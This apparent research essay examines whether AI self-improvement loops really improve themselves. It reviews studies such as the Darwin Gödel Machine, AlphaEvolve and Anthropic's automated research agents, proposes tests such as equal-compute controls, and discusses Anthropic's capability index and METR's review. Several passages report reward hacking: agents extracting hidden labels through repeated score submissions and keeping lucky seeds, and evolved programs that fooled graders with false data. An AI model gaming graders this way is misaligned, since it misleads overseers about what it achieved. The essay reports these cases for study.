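Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. When it checks its own answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. This triples the odds to 3 to 4, so 43% of the accepted answers are right. If training makes the model write answers like the accepted ones, its score more than doubles. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, two more rounds would bring its score to 87%.

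But these error rates may change. Suppose the 30% of wrong answers that the model accepted all contain a kind of mistake it can't recognise. After one round, every wrong answer it writes is of this kind, and it accepts them all. It is then no better at checking answers than at writing them, and because it still rejects 10% of its right answers, another round would lower its score from 43% to 40%.

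Song, Zhang and colleagues measured this difference in *Mind the Gap* (2024) and found that it tended to grow with the computing power used to train the model. Self-improvement usually stopped helping after two or three rounds. Models gained little on questions that only require remembering a fact, because a model that doesn't know the fact can't check it either. An outside checker matters most where a model is no better at judging answers than at producing them.

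### Agents that rewrite their own code

Other loops leave the model's weights alone and change the code around it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite itself only once it had proved that the change was beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system started with one simple coding agent and repeated three steps:

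1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies records of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and tries 50 more. The most promising agents try another 140.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The underlying model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. The standard error of a 50% score on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points, so luck can't explain most of the gain. Luck did inflate the gain on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

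The team ran two controls to see what the gain depended on. In one, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so a bad change made later progress harder. In the other, the first agent did all the editing and never benefited from the improvements. This version improved at first, but its gains soon shrank. The full system beat both controls on both benchmarks, which is fairly good evidence that the self-modification helped.

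The control is weaker evidence that self-modification is better than a good human-built editor, because its fixed editor was the first agent, which the team had deliberately kept basic. In the AIDE² experiment, the fixed editor was a mature commercial product, and replacing it with one of the improved agents made no clear difference to the final grade. The two results are compatible if a loop gains a lot from replacing a poor editor and little from replacing a good one.

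The changes were sensible but familiar. The agent learned to view files by line, replace specific pieces of text, and make several attempts and have a model choose the best. Its final score was comparable to that of the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. Zhang and colleagues had automated work that human engineers had already done elsewhere, which is useful but gives little evidence of how far such a loop could go.

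The improved code also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% and the best one 59.5%, a larger gain than with the model used during the search. The newer model scored no better than the old one in the first agent, so that agent's code was probably limiting it. The gain therefore came both from the loop, which improved the code, and from Anthropic, which built the model whose ability the better code brought out.

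People also supplied the benchmark, the rules for choosing parents and the archive, none of which the system could change. Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can edit both the agent that does the tasks and the procedure for making modifications. They improved across several domains. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and changes its own tools while working on a problem.

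The survey also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. Its developers had found that an agent's own score poorly predicted how good its descendants would be. That finding is a problem for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which relies on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself. All these systems still depend on a model that somebody else trained and on scored tasks.

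AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a similar search to improve programs other than itself. People supply the first program and write an evaluator that scores new versions. Gemini models propose changes to the programs, and the system keeps the ones that score well and builds on them. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

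AlphaEvolve also made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this sped up the training of the models it depends on. But a 1% saving on a 100-day training run is one day, and DeepMind said that such improvements took months to feed back into AlphaEvolve. The system's reliability comes mostly from its evaluators, which are also the main limit on what it can do, because it only works on problems where there is a good way to score the answers.

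### Nine agents and 800 hours of research

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents took over much more of the research. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. In the main task, the student had to use labels that were often wrong to learn which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

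Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

A value of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

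The comparison favored the agents because they had more time. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they had 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' 800. Still, few laboratories could hire people to do that much research for $18,000.

The agents themselves proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and shared their findings in a forum. One of their best methods, which scored 0.93, used a pattern of activity inside the student that seemed to separate good replies from bad ones, and gave more weight to the teacher's labels when they matched it. It then adjusted the student so that the order of the two replies had less effect on its verdict. The method that scored 0.78 estimated how likely each label was to be wrong and corrected for it. Both methods draw on knowledge the student already had, so the gain is partly elicitation, which was the purpose of the exercise.

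People chose the problem, models, data and measure of success. They also supplied the baseline code and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. A few sentences of human guidance therefore made a large difference, but giving the agents a fixed workflow made them perform worse.

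The scoring server was probably the most important outside source. The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their score. Agents found correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. They also tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions had effectively made the test set part of the search. The figure of 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high.

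Results on new tasks are more informative. The researchers applied the best method to mathematics and programming, where they could adjust its settings but not its design. It recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, about twice the human baseline. The second method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made programming worse. At least one of the agents' ideas was therefore useful beyond the data they had used to develop it.

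A method from the experiment failed to transfer to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, where its half-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. If the technical account is right, we can't tell from this result whether the best method would have worked. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't get a strong enough signal out of Sonnet 4, and they had tried only a simple way of doing so.

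A follow-up in August dealt with several of these weaknesses. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and they never saw the test examples or any part of a separate benchmark. On all ten problems, models trained with the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

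The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

A more informative test of how much the agents needed people was to give new groups of agents a human idea to start from. These groups did no better than agents that chose their own direction, whereas starting directions had helped a lot in April. The April and August experiments differ in too many ways to show that the newer model caused the change, but the August agents needed people mainly to decide what counted as success and to stop them cheating.

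In both experiments, Claude was an outside researcher that worked on small models much less capable than itself, so neither experiment shows Claude improving itself. They matter for self-improvement because a company could use the same kind of agents to work on successors to the model that runs them.

### Teachers that nobody mentions

Chen and colleagues banned Claude from writing good answers and training the small model to copy them. This shortcut would have raised the score because of Claude's ability rather than the method it was supposed to be inventing. A second copy of Claude therefore read the code for each method and rejected any that used training data from Claude, another leading model or any larger model.

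Most loops have no such check, and distillation can enter them without anyone trying to hide it. For example, a model might solve 4,000 of 10,000 practice problems. The developers keep those solutions, have a stronger model "repair" the 6,000 failed attempts, and train the first model on the whole set. The stronger model's reasoning is then in 60% of the examples, covering every problem the first model couldn't solve, even though the developers might reasonably describe the data as the first model's own corrected work.

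A stronger model can also act as the judge. If it only marks answers right or wrong, it reveals very little of the solution, but if it explains what went wrong, the explanation can contain most of it. A paper might call both "AI feedback", although the difference greatly affects how the system would do without the stronger model.

Sometimes the teaching took place before the experiment began. Developers now often include text from earlier or larger models in a model's first phase of training. A later self-improvement loop may use no teacher and still draw on what the model learned from one. For example, when DeepSeek's R1-Distill models improve through reinforcement learning, they are building on reasoning they learned from the much larger R1.

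To rule out a teacher's influence, an experimenter may need to know where the training data came from as well as what is in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The second copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training, although the lists had nothing to do with animals. The effect appeared only when teacher and student had started from the same or very similar models, and nobody has shown that a difficult skill can pass between models in this way.

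A gain made with this kind of help is just as useful. A small model that has learned from a large one may be what its users need. But the help affects what to expect next. A model that copies its teacher will usually improve more slowly as it catches up, while a system that finds its own improvements might keep going.

### The outside sources of each loop

The table covers only sources that were active while the loop ran. Every loop listed after Eurisko also started with a language model that people had trained on human writing.

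| Loop | Where the tasks came from | What judged the results | Other outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Traveller's published rules | A battle simulation, plus Lenat's regular reviews | 146 hand-written concepts and a starting fleet |
| STaR | Existing questions | An answer key | Worked examples, and the right answer as a hint |
| Absolute Zero | The model | A Python interpreter | Three task types designed by people |
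| R-Zero | A copy of the model | The model's majority vote | Rules for rewarding questions of suitable difficulty |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Public programming benchmarks | Tests written by programmers | A fixed archive and fixed rules for choosing parents |
| AIDE² | AI engineering tasks chosen by people | An automatic grader | A human-built editor running on a stronger model |
| AlphaEvolve | Problems chosen by people | Evaluators written by people | A starting program |
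| Anthropic's agents, April 2026 | Anthropic's researchers | A scoring server with the correct labels | Baseline code and starting directions |
| Anthropic's agents, August 2026 | Anthropic's researchers | Several benchmarks, one of them hidden | Published research, and monitors that blocked distillation |

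## What tests would tell the explanations apart?

A list of a loop's outside sources identifies possible causes of a gain. To find the actual cause, an experimenter has to remove a possible cause and check whether the gain disappears. The table lists each explanation's predictions. The old and new systems answer the fresh questions under the same conditions, and the equal-compute control has the loop's resources but can't build on its own improvements.

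| Explanation | Rerun of the whole process | Fresh questions | Checkpoint curve | Equal-compute control | Outside sources removed | Next round of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Returns if the flaw remains | Shrinks or vanishes | Steady on a continuous measure | Ties | No change | No real gain |
| Chance | Shrinks | Shrinks | A lone spike | Ties on average | No clear pattern | Falls back |
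| Leaked answers or cheating | Returns | Leaked answers stop helping, but an exploit may still work | Sharp rise on one benchmark | Ties if the control finds the same shortcut | Returns unless the leak came from them | Stalls once the shortcut gives full marks |
| Ordinary training | Usually returns, perhaps at another step | Survives on related tasks | Plateau, then a rise | Ties if the control trains as long | Survives if the reward stays | Levels off |
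| Ability already present | Returns | Survives | Fast early rise | Ties if the old model gets as many attempts | Mostly survives | Little more to gain |
| Outside sources | Returns while the help lasts | Survives | Rises when help arrives | Beats a control without the help | Shrinks or vanishes | Slows as the system catches up |
| Self-improvement | Returns in most runs | Survives | Rises when the system adopts its own changes | Beats it | Mostly survives | May gain again, but no more easily |
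| Recursive self-improvement | Returns in most runs | Survives | As above, over several rounds | Beats it by a growing margin | Mostly survives | Gains more for the same resources |

The table shows tendencies, and no single test distinguishes all the explanations. For example, gains from ordinary training and from self-improvement both hold up on fresh questions, and a model with a hidden teacher can outperform the control as easily as one that improves itself.

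### Tests that need no new runs of the loop

The easiest tests use records that already exist. An experimenter can regrade the old answers, read the transcripts and plot the score of every version the loop produced. Many progress curves show only the best score so far, so they can never fall. *Parthenon Law* (2026) describes a loop for improving legal agents in which the scores of successive versions varied by several points and never settled. Because the loop kept only audited gains, its curve still rose steadily from 45.3% to 55.8%.

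Records of finished runs can also show whether a change had any effect. One rewrite that AIDE² accepted included a rule for avoiding candidates with lucky scores. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over finished runs and found that it never changed which candidate the agent chose. Because the rule sounds sensible, a reader of the code might easily have given it some of the credit for any improvement.

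Fresh questions take a little more work, because both systems have to answer them. They are most informative when they come from a field the loop never worked on. AIDE²'s selection tasks included no weather forecasting, but its later agents did well at improving a weather model. But progress was less steady than the loop's own grades indicated. The final agent did worse than an earlier version on two of the four outside benchmarks, though both beat the starting agent on all four.

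The next step is to test the saved checkpoints or versions in order. If the score rises just after the system adopts a change, the experimenter can undo that change alone and test again. If the gain disappears, it depended on the change. This doesn't show who thought of the change, or whether a simpler one would have worked as well.

### The equal-compute control

For self-improvement, the key experiment is to repeat the loop alongside a control that has the same original version, compute, number of scored attempts and verifier. The loop builds on its own improvements, while the control starts every attempt from the original version. The control may keep its best result for the final comparison, but later attempts can't use it. If the two perform equally well at the end, many attempts and a good verifier were enough to produce the gain.

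It is hard to match both the number of attempts and the compute, because some attempts use more tokens than others. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 logged runs of three methods in which a model repeatedly edits programs and keeps good ones. Producing one edited program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt includes earlier programs, while writing one from scratch took 4,000 to 6,000. A comparison with equal numbers of attempts therefore gave the editing methods about six times as much compute.

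Whether the control gets the same number of attempts as the loop or the same number of tokens can decide the result. Suppose a loop makes 100 edits at 24,000 tokens each. The same tokens would be enough for 480 fresh programs at 5,000 each. If every fresh program has a 1% chance of solving the problem, a control limited to 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time, and one with 480 succeeds 99% of the time.

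Oved and colleagues compared editing existing programs with sampling fresh ones, using equal numbers of tokens. Editing led by 5% or less in 11 of 15 comparisons, trailed slightly in one, and led by 23 to 28% in the other three, all on the same geometry problem. Editing a good program kept improving the results on that problem, while on the other tasks a fresh program was almost as good. The comparison probably understates the value of editing somewhat, because it ended when fresh sampling had nearly stopped improving and editing had not.

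In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) instead gave each method the same budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program similar to AlphaEvolve, on four of them. A second simple method, which showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts could easily change with more runs.

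The control also needs the same human help as the loop. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints, and with that prompt it found its developers' best known result in all three runs. With a plainer prompt, it did so in one of three. On another problem, every search method lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. After Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem, all the methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. A loop that is given the better problem statement will beat a control that isn't, even if the loop doesn't build on its own work.

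A fair comparison matches two budgets, one for running a system and one for finding it. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 90 studies of self-improvement, point out that matching the first tests the final system, while matching the second tests the loop that produced it. AIDE² gave every version of its agent the same amount of money per task, so the final agent was better for the price. This doesn't show whether rewriting the latest agent for eight days worked better than spending the same money on independent rewrites of the first one.

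### Taking away the teacher

To remove a teacher, researchers usually rerun the loop with a weaker model, or the system itself, in the teacher's place. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) reports such a test on programming tasks in Go. DeepSeek-V4-Flash always did the tasks, and another model edited its scaffold.

| Model that edited the scaffold | Score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| None (starting scaffold) | 18.5 |
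| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself | 33.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model | 34.2 |

About 87% of the gain remained when DeepSeek edited its own scaffold, so it did not need a stronger teacher. But edits by GPT-OSS-20B worked just as well, and those were not self-improvement. The improvements seem to have been easy for any competent model to find, at least in this setting. A system that passes this test does not depend on a stronger teacher, but it may have no special talent for improving itself.

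A verifier is harder to remove because the loop may then have nothing to learn from. An experimenter can instead replace the verifier's scores with random ones, as Shao and colleagues did with rewards. Testing the effect of human edits requires rerunning the loop with no human intervention after the start.

### Is the new version better at improving?

A system can pass all these tests without being recursive. Suppose it scores 40% at first, 50% after one round and 56% after two. The second gain may be smaller than the first, 6 points rather than 10, because improvements are harder to find at 50%. If the original improver would have added only 3 points starting from 50%, the new improver doubled the gain.

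The test should therefore compare two improvers given the same starting system and the same resources. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) requires this comparison for any claim that an improver has got better, along with evidence that the system went on to use the revised improver. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a gain as recursive if the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems.

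Benchmark scores are a poor substitute, given the mismatch that *Huxley-Gödel Machine* found between an agent's score and its descendants' performance.

One way to run the comparison is to let improvements accumulate in the product while the original agent does all the editing. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) reports a control of this kind. Its score rose from 20% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, where the full system reached 50%, and from 14% to 28% on Polyglot, where the full system reached 38%. About three-fifths of the full system's gain on each benchmark was therefore possible without any improvement in the editor.

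The remaining two-fifths may be recursive, but the evidence is modest. The full system leads the control by 11 points on 200 SWE-bench tasks, about twice the standard error, and by 10 points on 50 Polyglot tasks, about one standard error. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, but the published comparison has only one score for the control.

A newer experiment, *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), found a smaller difference. Its agents revised their own code for ten generations by studying records of earlier revisions, without seeing any benchmark scores. The table shows the average results of two lines of agents on 120 SWE-bench tasks.

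| | GPT models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Initial agent does all the editing | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Improved agents edit, without earlier records | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| Improved agents edit, with earlier records | 76.2% | 86.7% |

Yang and colleagues think these results suggest that both the records and the changing editor helped. The full system had the highest average with both families of models. But its leads over the fixed editor, 1.6 and 2.9 points, are smaller than their standard errors of roughly 3 to 4 points, and one of the two GPT lines did slightly better with the fixed editor.

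Withholding the records from an improver separates the effect of what it has learned from the effect of the improver itself. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on robots, proposes a similar control that keeps the improver but removes its knowledge of earlier repairs.

The most direct test is to move the improver to a new task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried this in *Hyperagents* (2026), using programs in which a meta agent rewrites both itself and the task agent that does the work. These programs first improved themselves at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and at designing rewards for training robots. The team then froze each meta agent, gave it 50 attempts to improve a task agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and measured the improvement.

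The original meta agent typically didn't raise the score at all, while the improved ones raised it by 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team got a gain of 0.62 when it moved only the meta agent, and 0.10 when it moved only the task agent. This is good evidence that the meta agents had become better at improving task agents, and that the ability was useful outside the fields where they had developed it.

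The size of the difference is misleading. The initial task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the 0.63 came from fixing that. A fairer test would start both meta agents from a task agent that already formats its answers correctly. When the team gave an improved meta agent a good existing grader and 200 more rounds of self-modification, accuracy on the full benchmark rose only from 0.561 to 0.601.

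The advantage over the original also faded. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep improving, programs with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, which was not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

Neither these experiments nor the inconclusive ignition test on AIDE² showed a series of improvers that each clearly beat the last. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* recommends judging self-improving systems by their full record of performance within a total budget, which would make such a series easier to recognise.

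### A worked example

Test results rarely settle the question outright, but they can shift the probabilities. Suppose an observer hears of a jump and, before any tests, gives self-improvement a 5% chance of being its main cause. The system then passes three tests:

1. The gain survives fresh questions and new seeds.
2. The loop beats the equal-compute control.
3. The gain persists without the teacher or human edits.

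Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's probability by its likelihood, the chance of seeing that result if the explanation is true. It then divides each product by the sum of all five, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%. For self-improvement, the product is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 and the sum is 0.3625, so the new probability is 0.04 / 0.3625, or 11%. The likelihoods are in brackets.

| Explanation | At the start | After test 1 | After test 2 | After test 3 |
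|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement or chance | 35% | 5% (0.05) | 4% (0.3) | 3% (0.3) |
| Leakage or cheating | 25% | 7% (0.1) | 6% (0.3) | 4% (0.3) |
| Ordinary training or existing ability | 25% | 55% (0.8) | 16% (0.1) | 19% (0.5) |
| Outside help | 10% | 22% (0.8) | 45% (0.7) | 11% (0.1) |
| Self-improvement | 5% | 11% (0.8) | 29% (0.9) | 63% (0.9) |

The likelihoods are assumptions chosen to show the method. No one has measured how often each test misses a leaked answer or a hidden teacher.

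Fresh questions nearly rule out measurement error, luck and leakage, but leave ordinary training as the most likely explanation. The control counts heavily against ordinary training, and outside help becomes the most likely explanation until the last test. If the loop had passed the first test but only tied with the control, the probability of self-improvement would have fallen from 11% to below 2%.

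The answer also depends on the starting probabilities, so two people can accept the same three results and still disagree strongly. If the probability of self-improvement starts at 1% and the other explanations keep their proportions, it ends at 24%. If it starts at 20%, it ends at 89%.

Changing a single likelihood can matter as much. Suppose a teacher's influence could be hidden in the training data, and a gain from outside help therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the third test instead of 10%. The final probability of self-improvement is then 44%.

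### What a credible claim should publish

Most of these tests are possible only if the developer has kept and released the right records:

- Every run of the loop and the control, including failed and abandoned ones, with the scores of all versions.
- Every code change, with a note of whether the system, another model or a person wrote it, and who decided to keep it.
- The compute used to search, train and test, in tokens or processor-hours as well as money, and which of these the developer matched.
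- The origin of all the training data, including any answers that a stronger model corrected.
- Every human intervention after the start, such as a new prompt, a restart or a decision to stop.

Few studies come close to running the tests that would tell the explanations apart. Of the studies in Chen and colleagues' survey, 37% compared the loop with another use of the same budget. Only 19% had a null control, such as random rewards, and the same share accounted for noise when deciding which changes to keep. In 32%, the headline result relied at least partly on the same scores that had guided development.

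Outsiders can check some of this. With the finished system and its code, they can write new questions, change the grader and undo individual changes. With complete logs, they can recount the attempts and add up the tokens. Oved and colleagues needed no new searches for their main comparison because their logs already recorded the cost of every model call. Zhang and colleagues released the logs of all their Hyperagents experiments.

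Other facts are hard to verify from outside. A developer can leave out failed runs, and logs don't include the conversation in which a colleague suggested the crucial idea. The data behind a commercial model is usually secret. Anthropic concluded that human research explained Claude Mythos Preview's unusual gains. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the staff involved, but it said this was also the evidence it was least able to support publicly. It gave external reviewers more detail, which is better than asking everyone to take the company's word, though other people then have to trust the reviewers.

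Early reports can be wrong even when the people making them are honest. Anthropic followed up several early reports that the model had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that the contributions were smaller than reported or of a different kind. In some cases, a person had specified the approach and the model had reliably carried it out. Dated records of who proposed what would help settle such cases.

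### When the tests can't settle it

Three tests provide much less evidence if they share a flaw. In the worked example, suppose the full 25% probability of leakage or cheating is the chance that the loop, but not the control, found a way to fool the grader. If all three tests use that grader, the likelihood of the exploit passing each one is close to 1. The final probability of self-improvement is then 11% instead of 63%.

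The largest lead in Oved and colleagues' data was fivefold, on a task of scheduling 300 transactions. The winning program had scheduled only three of them, but the grader accepted it. When the team reran the programs and counted the transactions, the lead fell to 2%. On another task, some programs gave the grader false data about the cost of sending files across a network. Rerunning those programs produced the same false scores, and checking that every file arrived didn't reveal the problem either. Only a comparison with the real network showed that the data was false.

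The causes of a gain can also depend on one another. Without its archive of earlier agents, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 23% on SWE-bench instead of 50%, a loss of 27 points. Without improved editors, it lost 11 points. These losses add up to 38 points, but the whole gain was 30, so some of each part's effect must have depended on the other. There is therefore no correct way to divide the credit between the archive, which people designed, and the agents' own improvements. Testing a fourth version with neither part would show how much the two depended on each other.

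The last limit is cost. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of *s*, and the true difference between the loop and the control is *d*, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 95% standard needs roughly

runs on each side = 16 × (*s* / *d*)²

The Darwin Gödel Machine's three Polyglot runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much variation, two or three runs on each side of a comparison would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points, but detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 21 on each side. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. If SWE-bench runs vary as much as the Polyglot runs did, detecting a 2-point difference there would take about 42 runs in total, which would last more than a year and a half if done one after another.

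Some loops are much cheaper. SelfSearch's DeepSeek search cost $4.03, so repeating it 40 times and testing each run's final agents on 120 tasks would cost about $330. At that scale, there is little excuse for relying on one run. The ignition test cost far more because each of its roughly 300 rewrites needed a full round of grading.

Nobody is likely to train a leading commercial model 20 times to find out why it improved. The developer may be able to restart from a late checkpoint and repeat only the last stage, or run the control on smaller models. But a late checkpoint already includes any contribution from earlier stages, and a smaller model may lack the ability being tested. Outsiders can often only ask such a model new questions, which in the worked example would leave self-improvement at 11%.

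## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Outsiders judging whether AI is speeding up development across a whole company have to rely on progress curves, work records and staff reports, all of which can mislead. Anthropic is a good company to follow because it scores its models on a single index and let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks in 2026.

### One score from hundreds of benchmarks

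The index is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic introduced it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The calculation used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks link the two datasets, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

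Both indexes use item response theory, a method that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale. If a model has capability *C* and a benchmark has difficulty *D*, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

where *k* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *k* that best fit all the known scores. No model has to take every test, though a model with few results gets a less certain score.

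Suppose *k* is 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 150 and 95% on one of difficulty 120. A successor with a capability of 160 should score 73% and 98%. The improvement adds 23 points on the hard benchmark but only 3 on the easy one, where random variation could hide it. By April, most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview in this sense, so the model's AECI score had large error bars.

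### The same jump, measured two ways

To detect acceleration, Anthropic plots the AECI scores of the models that set a new record against time. It picks one of those models as a breakpoint, fits a straight line to each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The result is the slope ratio. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28. These two breakpoints gave the extremes (the slopes are rounded):

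| Breakpoint | Earlier growth, points per year | Later growth, points per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope hardly changes, because one extra model makes little difference to a long trend. The later slope more than doubles. Mythos Preview was announced only two months after Opus 4.6 was released, so in the second row a single step between two models determines the later slope. If Mythos Preview's score were 3 points too high, a slope measured over two months would be too steep by 18 points a year, which is more than the earlier slope itself. Over twelve months, the same error would add only 3 points a year.

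Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see how much the ratio changed. It still found a bend, but its size varied a good deal with the data and method. The company was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include, since a different reasonable selection could favour or penalise Mythos Preview.

A ratio above 1 can come from a single jump as well as from a lasting change in the pace of progress. Imagine an index that rises by 15 points a year. One unusual model adds 8 extra points, and then the old pace resumes. Growth over the first year is 23 points, a ratio of about 1.5. Over two years it averages 19 points a year, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. If the pace had doubled, the ratio would stay at 2. Telling the two cases apart requires results from later models.

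The first evidence pointed to a one-time jump, because Claude Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview, fell back near the old trend. Anthropic's method ignores any model that doesn't set a new record, so a weaker successor can't lower the fitted slope. The slope ratio therefore doesn't reflect Opus 4.7's result.

### Anthropic's case that people were responsible

The cause of the bend mattered under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The policy sets a threshold at roughly the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress, and the range of 1.86 to 4.28 is mostly above that. But Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, because it applies only to acceleration caused by AI, and more staff or computing power could also double the pace.

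Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to advances made by people, relying partly on interviews whose details it could not publish. Those people confirmed that the older, weaker models they had at the time had not helped them significantly.

Interviews are good evidence about who had an idea, but weaker evidence about smaller kinds of help spread across hundreds of projects. A researcher may clearly remember that no model suggested the crucial change, but have little idea how much longer the experiment would have taken if Claude had not written some of the code.

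A second argument is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the help its builders got from earlier models. If Mythos Preview itself sped up research, the effect would appear only in its successors. Anthropic used this to argue that the bend wasn't evidence of Mythos Preview speeding up research. The same delay makes the AECI a late warning, because a model that accelerates research will have been in use for months before the index can show it.

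When Anthropic investigated early reports of large contributions by the model, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed, which also supported its conclusion. But the company had followed up only the positive claims, which it acknowledged introduced some selection bias. Nobody looked as hard for contributions that staff had overlooked or credited to themselves.

The main reason for the decision was that Anthropic had used the model extensively and judged it nowhere near able to replace its researchers, especially the senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold.

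In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised this kind of reasoning because AI could speed up research substantially long before it replaced researchers. Anthropic had considered that possibility for Mythos Preview and thought it unlikely, though it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### What METR found in November

By August, Anthropic was less sure. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just below 2 times the earlier pace, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been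 more informative than "less than two".

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

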